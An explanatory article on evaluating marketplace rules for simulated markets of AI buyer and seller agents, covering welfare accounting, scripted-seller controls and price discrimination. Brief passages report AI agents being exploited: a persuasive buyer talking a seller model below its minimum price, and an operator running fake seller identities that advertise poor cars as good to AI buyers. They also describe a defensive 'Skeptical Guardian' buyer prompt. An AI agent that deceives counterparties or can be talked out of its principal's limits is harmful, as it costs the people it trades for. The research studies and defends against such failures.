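# Testing whether marketplace rules for AI buyer and seller agents improve welfare

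## Simulated markets of AI agents and the rules tested in them

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a simulated hotel market of AI buyers and sellers in which two marketplace rules appeared to raise the total value of trade by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units, depending on the size of the AI model. Zhu and Chang then checked this result by giving the markets with and without the rules the same offer format and the same method for buyers to choose. With those differences removed, the changes in value were +7.2, -13.9 and +23.8 units.

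A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model joined to software that turns its output into actions, such as sending a message, quoting a price or paying. In a simulated market, researchers let agents trade invented goods for invented money and compare how well the market does in runs with and without a rule. Such a rule, which limits what agents may say, ask or offer, is called a guardrail.

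Some AI agents can already shop for people. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI's Dots can make purchases through the accounts a user connects. However, the payment company Stripe recorded only about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. The simulations go a step further and give the shop an agent too. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, suggest that this could help people buy configurations a business could sell but doesn't list. Businesses rarely list them all, so a person who wants an unlisted one has to telephone and ask, a conversation two agents can have with almost no effort.

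AI agents can also go wrong in ways that human shoppers do not. In a simulation that Bansal and colleagues built, using the leading models of 2025, buyer agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that a fast reply gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. A marketplace operator would want to know about this bias before opening, and whether a proposed rule fixes it. Researchers also assign every buyer's valuations and every seller's costs in a simulation, so they know what each customer would have paid, which nobody knows on a live platform. They can put the same customer through the market twice, once with the rule and once without. Simulation also allows some experiments that would be unethical with people. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, point to the ethical limits on experiments that induce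 human subjects to deceive each other.

### How a language model becomes a buyer or a seller

The process starts with a role prompt, a text that specifies whom the model acts for and what goal it should pursue. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tell each of their 18 agents that it has no loyalty to the others, no obligation to cooperate, and no goal except its own total utility, a score for how well off it is. A model may not pursue the goal in its prompt, so this needs to be tested separately.

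Agents in these markets can also have private information. In a simple case from *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a shopper tells a buyer agent to pay at most $100 for a grinder, and a merchant tells a seller agent to accept no less than $90. Neither agent sees the other's limit. The buyer opens at $80, the seller asks for $100, and they settle at $95. Other simulations keep more than a price limit private. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), each buyer has a private willingness to pay and private weights on the terms of service, and each seller has private costs and weights of its own.

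The agents then exchange messages for a limited number of rounds. The software passes each message to the other side's model, which reads it along with its own instructions and replies. Eventually the seller (sometimes the buyer) states a structured offer that a program can carry out. In the grinder example, the offer is a short record of the product, the other party, the round and the price in cents. The platform checks the record against the market's rules before transferring any stock or money. Ng and Shen's software works in much the same way, and it sends the agent an explanation when it rejects an action.

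Finally, the studies differ in what accepts or rejects an offer. In Ng and Shen's market, the model itself decides. The hotel audit uses ordinary code that compares the offer with the values the researchers assigned to the buyer. This difference can determine the result, but it is easy to overlook in a paper's methods section.

### The hotel market

Zhu and Chang's market sells hotel rooms with six optional components: free cancellation, a quiet room, breakfast, a view, a high floor and late checkout. Each simulated buyer is a profile with a hidden value for every component, requirements that any deal must meet, a maximum price, a degree of urgency, and an outside option, which is what the buyer gets by walking away.

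In each encounter, the seller asks questions in two rounds and the buyer answers. The seller then makes one offer, with a base package at a single price and, if it chooses, optional extras at separate prices. In the corrected version of the market, code finds the permitted combination that leaves the buyer best off and accepts it if it is at least as good as the outside option. Suppose a buyer values late checkout at 30 and breakfast at 8, and the seller charges 15 for each as an extra. The code takes the late checkout but not the breakfast. Both the code's choice and Zhu and Chang's scoring use the assigned values, so a buyer agent that overstates how much it values breakfast can affect the offer it gets but not how the researchers value the deal.

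The two guardrails address two ways in which a seller might take advantage of a buyer:

- The information rule blocks questions and answers about budget, willingness to pay, urgency and alternatives. The seller may still ask what the buyer needs. A hotel can learn that a guest sleeps badly, for instance, but not that the guest has nowhere else to go tonight.
- The conduct rule restricts the base package to essential components. Everything else has to be an extra that the buyer can decline, so a seller cannot force a view on a guest who only wants a bed.

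An arm is one version of the market in an experiment. Two rules, each on or off, make four arms: None, Info, Conduct and Both. The headline figures compare Both with None, and the Info and Conduct arms can be used to test the effect of each rule by itself.

Zhu and Chang used the same Qwen2.5 model on both sides of each conversation, and tested versions with 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They ran the same 30 profiles in each of the four arms at each size, for a total of 360 conversations. All the profiles were held out, meaning that nobody had used them to design or tune the system. The first version of the study ran only the None and Both arms, for a total of 180 conversations. The models are small, date from 2024 and were run in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits. Zhu and Chang have not shown that the leading models of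 late 2026 would behave the same way.

### The software and the dice

The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, the offer format, the parser that extracts offers from the model's text, the retries after a malformed answer, and the decision code. Two parts that come up constantly in the hotel case are the offer schema, which is the fixed format in which a seller must state an offer, and the chooser, which is the code that decides which offer, if any, the buyer accepts. Both affect which deals are possible, though neither is a marketplace rule. For example, a seller whose schema has room for only one package and one price cannot sell breakfast as an extra, even if its prompt allows it.

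A generation is one run of the conversation for a given profile and arm. Run the same guest through the same arm again and the seller may ask different questions and arrive at a different price, because language models involve chance. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, fragment of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely candidates. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

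$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The hotel audit used a temperature of 0.2, which means each word's probability is raised to the power 5 and then rescaled so that the total is 1. If two candidate words start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they end up at about 0.88 and 0.12, so even at this low setting the less likely word is chosen roughly one time in nine. A conversation contains many such draws, and an early one can change the rest of the conversation.

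A seed is the number a program uses to compute its random draws. The same program with the same seed makes the same draws, so researchers can repeat a run exactly. A new seed gives a fresh sample. Seeds can also determine market conditions, such as how many customers arrive on a given day.

### Other rules that researchers test

A marketplace could impose many rules besides limits on questions and bundles, and reputation scores are the most familiar. Lei and colleagues show buyers a running count of each seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ng and Shen instead compute a score by adding nine tenths of the old score to one tenth of the latest outcome, which counts as 1 for a completed trade and 0 for a cheat. A seller with a perfect score of 1 drops to 0.9 after cheating once and to 0.81 after cheating twice in a row. This punishment is mild, and a few honest trades restore part of the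 lost score.

A staked warranty puts money behind a claim. In the version that Lei and colleagues study, the seller may deposit a sum E in escrow when it advertises a product as high quality. A buyer who receives something worse can pay a fixed fee to challenge, and if the claim was false the seller forfeits the deposit to the buyer. Prices in this market depend only on the advertised quality, so a cheat gains the difference in production cost, C(high) - C(low). If buyers challenge false claims with probability q, cheating under a warranty loses money on average, compared with honesty, whenever

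$$qE > C(\text{high}) - C(\text{low}).$$

The deposit therefore has to be large and the challenge cheap, or buyers will not bother to challenge and q will fall. Since the warranty is voluntary, a seller who means to cheat can leave it off, and the hope is that buyers will notice it is missing.

Ng and Shen test mediation in a barter market where the trader who receives a proposal can take the offered goods and deliver nothing in return. Traders may hand a trade over to a mediator, a neutral program that can carry out both halves of the exchange or cancel it. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the mediator itself proposes a trade, and each agent privately accepts or rejects it. That study also varies how much the agents learn about each other's values, which is similar to the hotel audit's information rule. Ng and Shen also compare several arrangements without a mediator, including binding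 contracts with a penalty for breach, sanctions that an agent pays to impose, and the right to cut off a trading partner.

All of these assume that traders' identities are known. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market where they are not. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and a single operator runs three, six or nine of the sellers under separate names, advertising poor cars as good ones. Each name has a reputation, which is the share of positive votes among its last ten. When that falls below 0.3, the operator drops the name and starts a new one at 0.8. As a defence, the paper tests a "Skeptical Guardian" prompt, which tells a buyer to compare the price with the claimed quality, and the description with the seller's reputation. With six fake sellers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the buyers, the prompt cut the fake sellers' share of revenue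 by about 30% without a large drop in trading volume.

Agent Bazaar's other market simulates a price war. Five firms sell the same good for a year, and customers buy from the cheapest firm they can see. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and none for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Karten and colleagues ran each setting with only three seeds, so 87% means 13 of 15 firms. Gemini's bankruptcies fell to 7% when all five firms were given a prompt telling them to keep prices above cost. But when customers could compare all five firms, at least 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even with this prompt.

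Neither prompt is quite a guardrail, because a platform can show everyone a reputation score but usually cannot rewrite the instructions of a customer's agent. Results from a better-instructed buyer may therefore be weak evidence of what the platform could achieve with a rule.

### The order of an audit

An auditor checking a report that a guardrail improved a simulated market must first define "improved", because a rule that only lowers the price of the same deal moves money from seller to buyer without increasing their combined gain. Tests with sellers that follow a fixed script then show under what kind of seller behaviour the rule could help, and a test of the role prompts shows whether the AI sellers behave that way. Next, the auditor gives every arm the same scaffold to isolate the rule's effect, and repeats the conversations to see how much of that effect was luck. Thirty invented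 hotel guests and one family of models are a narrow base, so the auditor also tests new scenarios and other models. Real sellers would look for ways around a rule that cost them money, so simulated sellers should be able to do the same before anyone gives a verdict. The evidence may still be too weak to show whether the rule works.

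## Defining the outcome: who gains, who loses and whether total value grows

A hotel booking can benefit the guest, the hotel or both, and a marketplace rule can change the size of the gain as well as who gets it. Zhu and Chang keep these effects apart with a few lines of accounting. Let S be the set of components in the deal the buyer accepts, such as a room with late checkout, and let p be the total price. V(S) is what those components are worth to the buyer, C(S) is what they cost the seller to provide, and o is the buyer's outside option. Then

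$$\text{buyer surplus} = V(S) - p - o$$

$$\text{seller profit} = p - C(S)$$

The outside option counts against the buyer because a guest who books gives up the next-best alternative. Welfare is the sum of the two:

$$\text{welfare} = [V(S) - p - o] + [p - C(S)] = V(S) - C(S) - o$$

The price cancels because the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Without a sale, all three quantities are zero because the buyer has only the outside option and the seller has no revenue or costs.

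A rule can create welfare only by changing which encounters end in a sale or what the sales contain. If the same deals close at different prices, the rule has only moved value between buyers and sellers. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) is a simpler case because its buyer and seller agents bargain over a single item, so the contents of the deal can't vary. Total welfare is the gap between their valuations if they agree on any price, and zero if they don't.

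### One guest, several deals

Suppose a room is worth 180 to a guest and costs the hotel 100. Late checkout is worth 25 and costs 8. Breakfast is worth 12 and costs 18. The guest's outside option is worth 20.

The room alone produces welfare of 180 - 100 - 20 = 60. Late checkout adds 17 and breakfast would subtract 6, so the best possible deal is the room with late checkout, which gives this guest's first-best welfare of 77. Zhu and Chang calculate first-best welfare for every profile by starting from what the guest requires and adding each option that is worth more to the guest than it costs the seller. If the resulting deal would have negative welfare, the first best is no sale, with welfare of zero.

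| Outcome | Price | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and late checkout | 185 | 0 | 77 | 77 |
| Room and late checkout | 150 | 35 | 42 | 77 |
| Room, late checkout and forced breakfast | 185 | 12 | 59 | 71 |
| Room only | 150 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| No sale | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the price from 185 to 150 transfers 35 from the seller to the guest and leaves total welfare at 77. Forcing breakfast into the package lowers welfare to 71, and losing late checkout lowers it to 60, whatever the price.

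Judging a market by buyer surplus alone can be misleading, because buyer surplus rises in the breakfast row while total value falls. At a price of 185, the hotel includes the unwanted breakfast at no extra charge. This leaves the guest 12 better off but costs the hotel 18, so the total falls by 6.

### When a high price destroys value

The price cancels out only if the deal closes, and it can affect whether the deal closes. In the example, the guest walks away at a price of 186, and welfare drops from 77 to 0. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, derives the same identity for AI agents that buy subscriptions, and adds that a change in price can also change which seller gets the sale and therefore what the service costs to produce.

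How much this matters depends on the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference by simulating two kinds of market in which AI agents set prices for competing firms. In one, the goods are identical and 1,000 units always sell at the lowest posted price. Each unit costs 0.10 and is worth 0.36 to consumers, so total welfare is 260 per period at any permitted price. Consumers received between none and 96% of that, depending on how the researchers set up the agents, though some setups were run only once.

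In the other market the products differ, and some customers stop buying as prices rise. The agents in the baseline setup kept prices close to the level that would maximise the firms' joint profit. Consumer surplus fell to 33.7, from 71.5 at the prices where no firm could gain by changing its own price alone, while the firms' profit rose from 44.6 to 67.4. Consumers lost more than firms gained, so total value fell by 15.0. A rule that restrained prices would increase total value in this market, but would only redistribute it in the market with identical goods.

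Many gains to one side combine new value with a transfer from the other. Ning compares two versions of a buyer agent that chooses between subscription contracts. One reads verified totals of what each contract will cost, and the other writes out the arithmetic for a calculator. Ning then estimates which prices sellers would choose in response, taking the case that is worst for consumers. With verified totals, consumer surplus was 20.14 higher, seller profit was 14.51 lower and the total was 5.64 higher (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). Only about 28% of the consumers' gain was new value, and the rest came from sellers. These numbers are more useful for illustrating the accounting than as evidence about disclosure, since the consumer gain ranged from -13.32 to 33.77 when Ning resampled the scenarios and solved for the sellers' prices again.

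Ning also leaves out the cost of producing the verified totals. A cost of 5.64 per decision would wipe out the gain in total value if nobody changed their behaviour because of it. Similarly, a marketplace that pays for guardrail software to read and block messages should subtract that expense from any gain the rule produces.

Counting how often the buyer agent picks the best offer can't replace measuring the value it obtains, because an agent that picks the best offer more often can still earn the buyer less. In an example from Ning, three choices are worth 100, 99 and 0 to the buyer. An agent that picks the best one 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise earns 90 on average. An agent that picks the best one only 80% of the time, but otherwise takes the one worth 99, earns 99.8 on average.

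### Sales that never happen

An average over completed sales leaves out the encounters in which a rule prevented a sale. Let q be completion, the share of encounters that end in a sale, and let w be the average welfare of a completed sale. Average welfare per encounter is then q × w, because failed encounters contribute zero. If the subscript 0 means without the rule and 1 means with it, the change splits into two parts:

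$$q_1 w_1 - q_0 w_0 = \underbrace{(q_1 - q_0)\,w_0}_{\text{completion}} + \underbrace{q_1\,(w_1 - w_0)}_{\text{value per sale}}$$

In a hypothetical example with 100 guests, 80 book without the rule and the average booking is worth 70, which makes 56 per guest. With the rule, 60 book and the average booking is worth 80, which makes 48 per guest. Averaging over completed bookings alone would show a gain of 10, even though value per guest fell by 8. The drop in bookings reduced value per guest by 14, and the higher value per booking added back 6.

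Even the 6 may not mean that any booking improved. The 20 lost bookings could have been worth only 40 each, in which case removing them would raise the average from 70 to 80 without changing any remaining booking. Because the same guest profiles go through both arms, a researcher can check for this by comparing results only for guests who booked in both.

The split also depends on the order of the calculation. If lost sales are valued at the new average of 80 instead of the old one, completion accounts for -16 and value per sale for +8, but the total is still -8. When Ning divides a consumer gain of 25.51 between the buyer's software and the sellers' prices, the order even changes the sign of the software's contribution, from -5.48 to +2.19. Researchers should therefore state which order they used and be cautious about any explanation that holds in only one. Zhu and Chang use the split to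 show that most of the gain remaining at 14 billion parameters came from completion.

Benchmarks for negotiating agents use similar accounting. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of the available surplus an agent captures by multiplying its agreement rate by its average share in the deals it reaches. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) records the agreement rate because a score based only on agreed deals would reward an agent that could "take one excellent deal and abandon the rest". The agents that captured the most per deal in that benchmark were also the ones that occasionally held out until the talks collapsed.

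But more sales are not always better. Zhang and colleagues include negotiations in which the buyer's maximum price is below the seller's minimum, and count any agreement in them as a failure. In the hotel example, a guest with an outside option of 100 should not book, because even the best deal would have a welfare of -3 and require the hotel to sell at a loss.

Technical failures should be counted too. In Ning's calculator version, 13.8% of the answers were invalid, and Ning treats these as decisions not to buy. Not buying happened to be the best choice for about a quarter of them. Most of the others were costly mistakes, so excluding the invalid answers would have made the agent look better than it was. If one arm of a hotel experiment produces more unreadable offers than the other, the researchers should likewise keep those encounters in the average as failed sales.

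### What the buyer gives up

If the guest's outside option falls from 20 to -40 and nothing else changes, the score for the room with late checkout rises from 77 to 137 (205 - 108 + 40), even though the guest gets the same room at the same cost to the hotel.

A negative outside option means the guest's alternative is worse than getting nothing and paying nothing. In the hotel audit, Zhu and Chang set the outside option at 150 minus the alternative's price and a penalty for its quality, so a rival room at 170 with a penalty of 20 gives -40. Of the 60 profiles in their full evaluation panel, 43 had negative outside options.

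The guest in the example would pay up to 185 with an outside option of 20, but up to 245 with an outside option of -40. With the worse outside option, high prices drive fewer guests away, so a rule that restrains prices prevents fewer lost sales, but each sale it saves counts for 137 instead of 77. Losing late checkout reduces the deal's value by 17 in both cases, which is 22% of 77 but only 12% of 137, so the contents of the deal matter less by comparison. If a test panel is full of guests with very poor outside options, a rule that produces a few more sales can therefore look very valuable.

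Some real guests do have a negative outside option, like a traveller who has missed the last train, but anyone who can cancel the trip for free has an outside option of at least zero. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that their panel may not resemble the customers of a real marketplace, and they make no general welfare claims from it. A simple check is to rerun the market with every negative outside option raised to zero. Rescoring the old deals isn't enough, because some guests would now refuse them.

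Ignoring the outside option altogether would be the opposite mistake. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for expert services, such as repairs, in which the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. All the agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Customers who stay out of the market earn 1.6 per round. In one condition, with self-interested sellers whom customers could recognise from round to round, the four customers together earned 55 over 16 rounds. They would have earned about 102 by staying out, so the market left them worse off, but a measure that ignored the outside option would count the 55 as a modest gain.

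### Counting only the customers

Researchers don't always measure both sides. In Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market of restaurants and building contractors from 2025, Bansal and colleagues use consumer welfare as a key metric. For each transaction they calculate

$$\text{utility} = \text{value} \times \text{fit} - \text{price}$$

Fit is 1 if the transaction includes every item and amenity the customer needs, and 0 otherwise. A customer who needs parking but buys a meal at a restaurant without it therefore pays and gets no value. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed transactions. In the benchmark they call optimal, each customer buys from the cheapest business that meets every requirement. They chose to measure consumer welfare because the customers' agents drive the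 market process. The measure leaves out sellers' costs and profits.

Suppose a customer wants a meal with an average price of 20, which gives the meal a value of 40 to the customer. Restaurant A charges 15 and restaurant B charges 24, and both meet the customer's needs. The customer's utility is 25 at A and 16 at B, so A counts as the optimal choice. If the meal costs either restaurant 10 to make, total welfare is 30 in both cases, and choosing A over B only shifts 9 from the restaurants to the customer. If the meal instead costs A 14 and B 8, total welfare is 26 at A and 32 at B, so the choice that maximizes the customer's utility creates less total value.

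This also makes some of the results hard to interpret. In a post for Microsoft Research, Bansal and colleagues report that raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced consumer welfare from 1,800 to 600 when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the customers' agent, and from nearly 2,000 to 1,400 when OpenAI's GPT-5 was. Some of the fall could come from customers paying more for suitable meals, which benefits the restaurants, and some from customers buying meals that don't suit them, which wastes the cost of making the food. The researchers report that Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted, so waste is likely in its case, but the metric doesn't separate waste from higher payments. Consumer welfare is still a reasonable measure of how well an agent serves its customer, which is much of what the study is about. The researchers say their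 setup is not definitive and invite others to add richer measures.

In a starker case, Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise the combined payoff of seller and customer. Customers earned an average of 405 per market over 16 rounds, more than under any other instruction, while the sellers lost 60. A score that counted only consumers' gains would rank this market first, though real sellers could not keep losing money. Sellers told to care about fairness produced about the same total payoff, between 340 and 350, without ruinous losses.

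A marketplace operator might reasonably care more about buyers' gains than about the total, because buyers may be poorer than sellers or the law may give them special protection. Adding the two sides' gains treats a unit of money as equally valuable to everyone, and Ning notes that a planner may prefer to weight the parties differently.

The operator should then state that goal, preferably before seeing the results and with a weight for each side. If it picks the goal afterwards, it can call almost any rule a success, because most rules help somebody. In the hotel table, a rule that turned the first row into the fourth would take away the guest's late checkout but cut the price from 185 to 150. The guest would gain 10 and the hotel would lose 27. An operator that counts one unit for the guest as worth three for the hotel should adopt the rule, and one that counts it as worth two should not.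 Either choice is defensible, but neither operator can claim that the rule increases total value.

Zhu and Chang ask that every report show completion, buyer surplus, seller profit and welfare together, and say which is the goal. These measures don't always move together. In their own tests with scripted sellers, buyers gained exactly the same amount in two markets, but total welfare rose in one and fell in the other.

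### Values assigned and values stated

Researchers can calculate these outcomes only if they know V, C and o. They should therefore score deals using the values they assigned, as the hotel audit does, rather than the values the agents state. If a guest's agent tells the hotel that breakfast is worth 30 when its assigned value is 12, a score based on that statement would overstate the value created by 18 units.

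The problem is worse when the experiment tests a guardrail. The hotel audit's information rule, for instance, changes what agents say about the quantities the researchers need. If the researchers use stated values, measured welfare could differ between the arms even if every guest got the same room at the same price.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) follows the older practice in experimental economics of assigning traders private price limits. Each of 11 buyers has a maximum price and each of 11 sellers a minimum, with both sets spread evenly from $0.75 to $3.25. Because the researchers set these limits, they can calculate the greatest possible gain from trade, $7.50 per round, and compare any set of trades with it without relying on the agents to report their limits.

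Assigned values make the accounting checkable, but the results depend on the values the researchers chose. In the hotel example, forced breakfast lowers welfare because breakfast costs 18 to provide and is worth 12 to guests. If it cost 10, the package's welfare would be 79 instead of 71, and a rule that led guests to go without breakfast would lower welfare. An auditor should check how often the assigned values make an option worth less than it costs, because a rule against forced extras can prevent this waste only where it exists.

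## Using scripted sellers to learn when a rule can help

If a platform adds a rule to a market run by language models and welfare does not change, the rule may be useless, the sellers may never have done what it forbids, or the scoring may have missed the benefit. An auditor can start to separate these explanations by testing the rule on a scripted seller, which follows a fixed program instead of a language model. Because the auditor wrote the program, they can work out in advance what the rule should do and compare that with the measured result.

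Economists used this method long before language models. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers, restricted only by a ban on trading at a loss. The auctions still achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Because the programs had no skill, Gode and Sunder attributed this result to the structure of the auction.

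*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) later showed how much depended on one detail of that structure, the original auction's rule that every trade cancelled all outstanding offers. With 200 random traders, the auction captured 91% of the possible gains on average under this rule, and only 50% when offers stayed in place. Random traders couldn't adapt to the change and hide its effect, as human traders might have.

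A language model is a poor substitute for a scripted seller in this role. According to *E-Commerce Bench*, a model's prices vary from run to run, and a persuasive buyer may talk it into selling below its own minimum. That benchmark therefore uses fixed code for every decision about price and acceptance, and uses a language model only to put the decisions into words. Zhang and colleagues also use programmed opponents, in six varieties that include a hard bargainer and one with noisy prices.

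Medical researchers use controls, which are comparisons with a known answer. A positive control has a known effect and a negative control is known to have none, as *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* explains for vaccine safety studies. In a simulated market, a positive control pairs the rule with a seller whose behaviour it must improve, and a negative control pairs it with a seller it cannot affect. For the conduct rule, the negative control could be a seller that never forces extras on anyone.

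*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) adds that a negative control must share the sources of bias in the main comparison. In a market simulation, this means each arm of the control should run the same software as the matching arm of the real experiment. If one arm has a more generous chooser, the control will show a gain where there should be none. The paper also advises researchers to state in advance what they will count as a null result. With a fixed script and no randomness, a null result is a change of exactly zero.

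### The two scripts in the hotel audit

Zhu and Chang wrote two scripted sellers and ran each against all 60 profiles in all four arms. They used the same offer schema, chooser and scoring as for their language models.

- The profit maximiser goes through the possible offers, calculates the profit from each and makes the most profitable one. If two offers are equally profitable, it picks the one with higher welfare.
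- The inefficient bundler looks for optional components that are worth less to the buyer than they cost the seller. If the conduct rule is off, it forces up to two of them into the base package.

The most a buyer will pay for a package S is its value minus the outside option, V(S) - o, so a seller that charges the maximum earns

$$[V(S) - o] - C(S),$$

which is the same as the welfare of the deal. The most profitable package is therefore also the one with the highest welfare. For the guest in the earlier example, that is the room with late checkout, at a price of 185 and a profit of 77. A seller that forces breakfast into the package can raise the price by only 12, to 197, but pays 18 more in costs, so its profit falls to 71.

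The same thing happened across the 60 profiles. Without rules, the profit maximiser left buyers with nothing and achieved 100% of first-best welfare, an average of 169.1 per profile. Zhu and Chang report how each outcome changed when they added both rules:

| Scripted seller | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximiser | +44.0 | -68.5 | -24.5 |
| Inefficient bundler | +44.0 | -25.3 | +18.7 |

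The buyers' gain is identical because they start and finish in the same place with both sellers. Without rules their surplus is zero, and under both rules the two scripts produce the same outcomes. Subtraction gives the averages behind the changes:

| Seller and arm | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximiser, None | 0 | 169.1 | 169.1 |
| Inefficient bundler, None | 0 | 125.9 | 125.9 |
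| Either seller, Both | 44.0 | 100.6 | 144.6 |

With the rules, welfare is 144.6 in both markets, which is lower than the profit maximiser achieved without them but higher than the bundler did. The bundler's forced extras wasted 43.2 per profile. The rules removed that waste but introduced a loss of 24.5, for a net gain of 18.7.

Based on these figures, if buyers met the two kinds of seller at random, the pair of rules would raise welfare only when more than 24.5/43.2, or about 57%, of the sellers were inefficient bundlers.

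The loss of 24.5 probably comes from the information rule. A seller that knows every value loses nothing under the conduct rule, since it can charge the guest in the example 160 for the room and 25 for late checkout as an extra, for the same total of 185. Zhu and Chang also ran the scripts with each rule alone. Those results would settle the question, but their paper reports only the comparison of Both with None.

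### When the seller has to guess

Price discrimination means charging different buyers different prices for reasons other than cost. In its perfect form, the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer will pay. Varian (1987) proves in *Price Discrimination* that such a seller produces an efficient amount, even though it takes the whole surplus. But he says perfect price discrimination is uncommon because sellers rarely know exactly what a buyer would pay and can't credibly threaten to walk away after one refusal. The hotel simulation removes the second obstacle by allowing only one offer.

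Hiding the buyer's value brings back the first obstacle, and the effect on welfare depends on the mix of buyers. Suppose 100 guests each want a room that costs the hotel 100 to provide. Some would pay up to 200 and the rest up to 130. If the hotel cannot tell them apart, its sensible prices are 200 and 130. At 200 it earns 100 from each high-value guest and loses the others, and at 130 it earns 30 from every guest, so it should charge 200 whenever more than 30% of the guests are high-value.

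The table compares a hotel that knows each guest's type, one that guesses correctly 80% of the time for both types, and one that knows only the overall mix.

| Guests (high-value / low-value) | Hotel's knowledge | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | Exact | 0 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| 50 / 50 | 80% correct | 700 | 5,500 | 6,200 |
| 50 / 50 | Mix only | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
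| 20 / 80 | Exact | 0 | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| 20 / 80 | 80% correct | 280 | 3,640 | 3,920 |
| 20 / 80 | Mix only | 1,400 | 3,000 | 4,400 |

Suppose a hotel knows exactly how much each guest values a room, and a rule then limits it to knowing only the mix of guest types. With equal numbers of each type, the hotel charges everyone 200. Fifty guests stop booking, welfare falls by 1,500, and no guest gains. With 20 high-value guests, the hotel charges 130, everyone still books, and the rule transfers 1,400 from the hotel to the guests. The profit maximiser's result in the hotel audit, where buyers were better off and welfare was lower, could be a mixture of these two cases.

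The rule can increase welfare if the hotel was guessing which guests were high-value. In the 20/80 market, a hotel that guesses right 80% of the time mistakes 16 low-value guests for high-value ones, quotes them 200 and loses them. Under the rule, it charges everyone 130, so those guests book and welfare rises by 480. In the 50/50 market, the same rule lowers welfare by 1,200. It also costs the guests 700, because ten high-value guests had been getting the low price by mistake.

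*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) proves a general version of this for a monopolist. Depending on what the seller learns, the outcome can be any combination in which buyers get at least zero, the seller gets at least its profit from a single price, and the total is no more than the efficient maximum. The guests in the 50/50 market could therefore receive anything from 0 to 1,500. Protecting individual buyers' privacy doesn't determine the outcome either. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (2026) shows that a platform can achieve each attainable division of the surplus with a public signal that reveals nothing about any one buyer's willingness to pay. This works because the seller can combine the signal with reports from other buyers.

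An auditor therefore has to find out how much a seller can still infer when the information rule is on, which may be a lot. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer agent shop for headphones for a consumer whom the prompt described in words, without a budget. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the consumer's maximum price. On average, its estimates rose by $1.00 for every $1 increase in the intended maximum, with a typical error of $48 on a range from $50 to $500. They still rose by $0.93 per $1 when Alavi and Nozari removed details such as occupation and lifestyle from the conversations, but by only $0.21 when the buyer agent had a confidential dollar budget instead of a description.

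Alavi and Nozari wrote the descriptions to suggest particular spending levels, so other descriptions may reveal less. Still, the hotel audit's information rule lets sellers ask what a guest needs, and the answers could reveal much of what the rule is supposed to hide. The rule might then make these sellers' good guesses only slightly less accurate. Running the scripts with several levels of seller knowledge would help show how much this matters.

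### Why a seller would force extras on buyers

The inefficient bundler earns 43.2 less per profile than the profit maximiser, so a seller that wanted profit and knew the buyers' values would not behave this way. Not knowing those values would not give it a reason to, either. Suppose a hotel charges P for a room with compulsory breakfast, and breakfast costs the hotel 18. It could instead charge P - 18 for the room and 18 for an optional breakfast. Guests who value breakfast at more than 18 would still pay P in total. The others would pay 18 less, but the hotel would save 18 by not feeding them. Its profit per guest would be unchanged, and some guests who would have refused the package may now book. This agrees with an earlier result, reported by Varian, that offering goods both separately and as a package is always at least as profitable as offering only the package.

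Wasteful bundles in this market must therefore have some cause other than intelligent profit-seeking. A seller might misjudge what breakfast is worth to its guests, or its software might not let it sell extras separately. Imagine that one guest values the room at 150 and breakfast at 40, and another values them at 180 and 10. If the hotel can offer only one package at one price, it makes a profit of 144 by selling both guests a room with breakfast for 190 each, compared with 100 by selling them the room alone for 150 each. It therefore does better by including breakfast for both guests, even though breakfast is wasted on the second.

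Other bundles waste nothing and only help the seller capture more of the value. In a classic example that Varian retells, one cinema would pay $9,000 for a first film and $3,000 for a second, and another would pay $10,000 and $2,000. If the seller prices the films separately, it earns the most by charging $9,000 for the first and $2,000 for the second, or $11,000 per cinema. If it sells them as a package, it can charge each cinema $12,000. If supplying the films costs nothing, a ban on packages saves each cinema $1,000 and leaves welfare unchanged, since both cinemas show both films either way.

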